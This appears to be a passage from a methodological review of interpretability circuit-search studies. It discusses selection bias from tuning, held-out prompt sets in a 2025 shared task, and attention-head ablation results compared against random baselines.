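Tuning needs its own prompts because choosing between settings is another selection. A researcher who tries 50 equally good configurations and reports the best one on the test prompts inflates its score by about 2.2 standard deviations of the error. The 2025 shared task guarded against this by using separate prompts for training, validation, public testing and private testing. According to Arad and colleagues, the private IOI set contained names and objects absent from the public prompts, and entrants could test on it only by uploading their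 circuits. Some of the groups were small, though. The multiple-choice task had 50 private prompts and IOI had 1,000, so random errors are about 4.5 times as large on the multiple-choice task if individual prompts vary equally.

Some search studies meet these standards better than others. Li and colleagues were among the more careful. They chose BUC's heads on one batch of prompts, evaluated them on another, and compared them with 120 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. BUC's sets removed 66% to 92% of the count effect, while the random sets removed 2% to 7% on average. But the prompts vary only for the random arrangement of symbols, so for the other three arrangements the second batch repeated the first.

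Their tests on other inputs are more convincing. Ablating the same heads still removed 61% to 84% of the effect for pairs of counts that the search had not used. They also selected eight heads using only symbolic prompts and tested them on written reports, where the model had to say whether more reports supported one state than another. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers. A chance fit to the symbolic prompts is very unlikely to explain that difference.

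Chance could affect the results more in other studies. Wu and Barez selected the best of ten, which inflates the final score by about 1.5 standard deviations if the ten errors are independent. JuntaLearner's tuned scores may be inflated for a similar reason.
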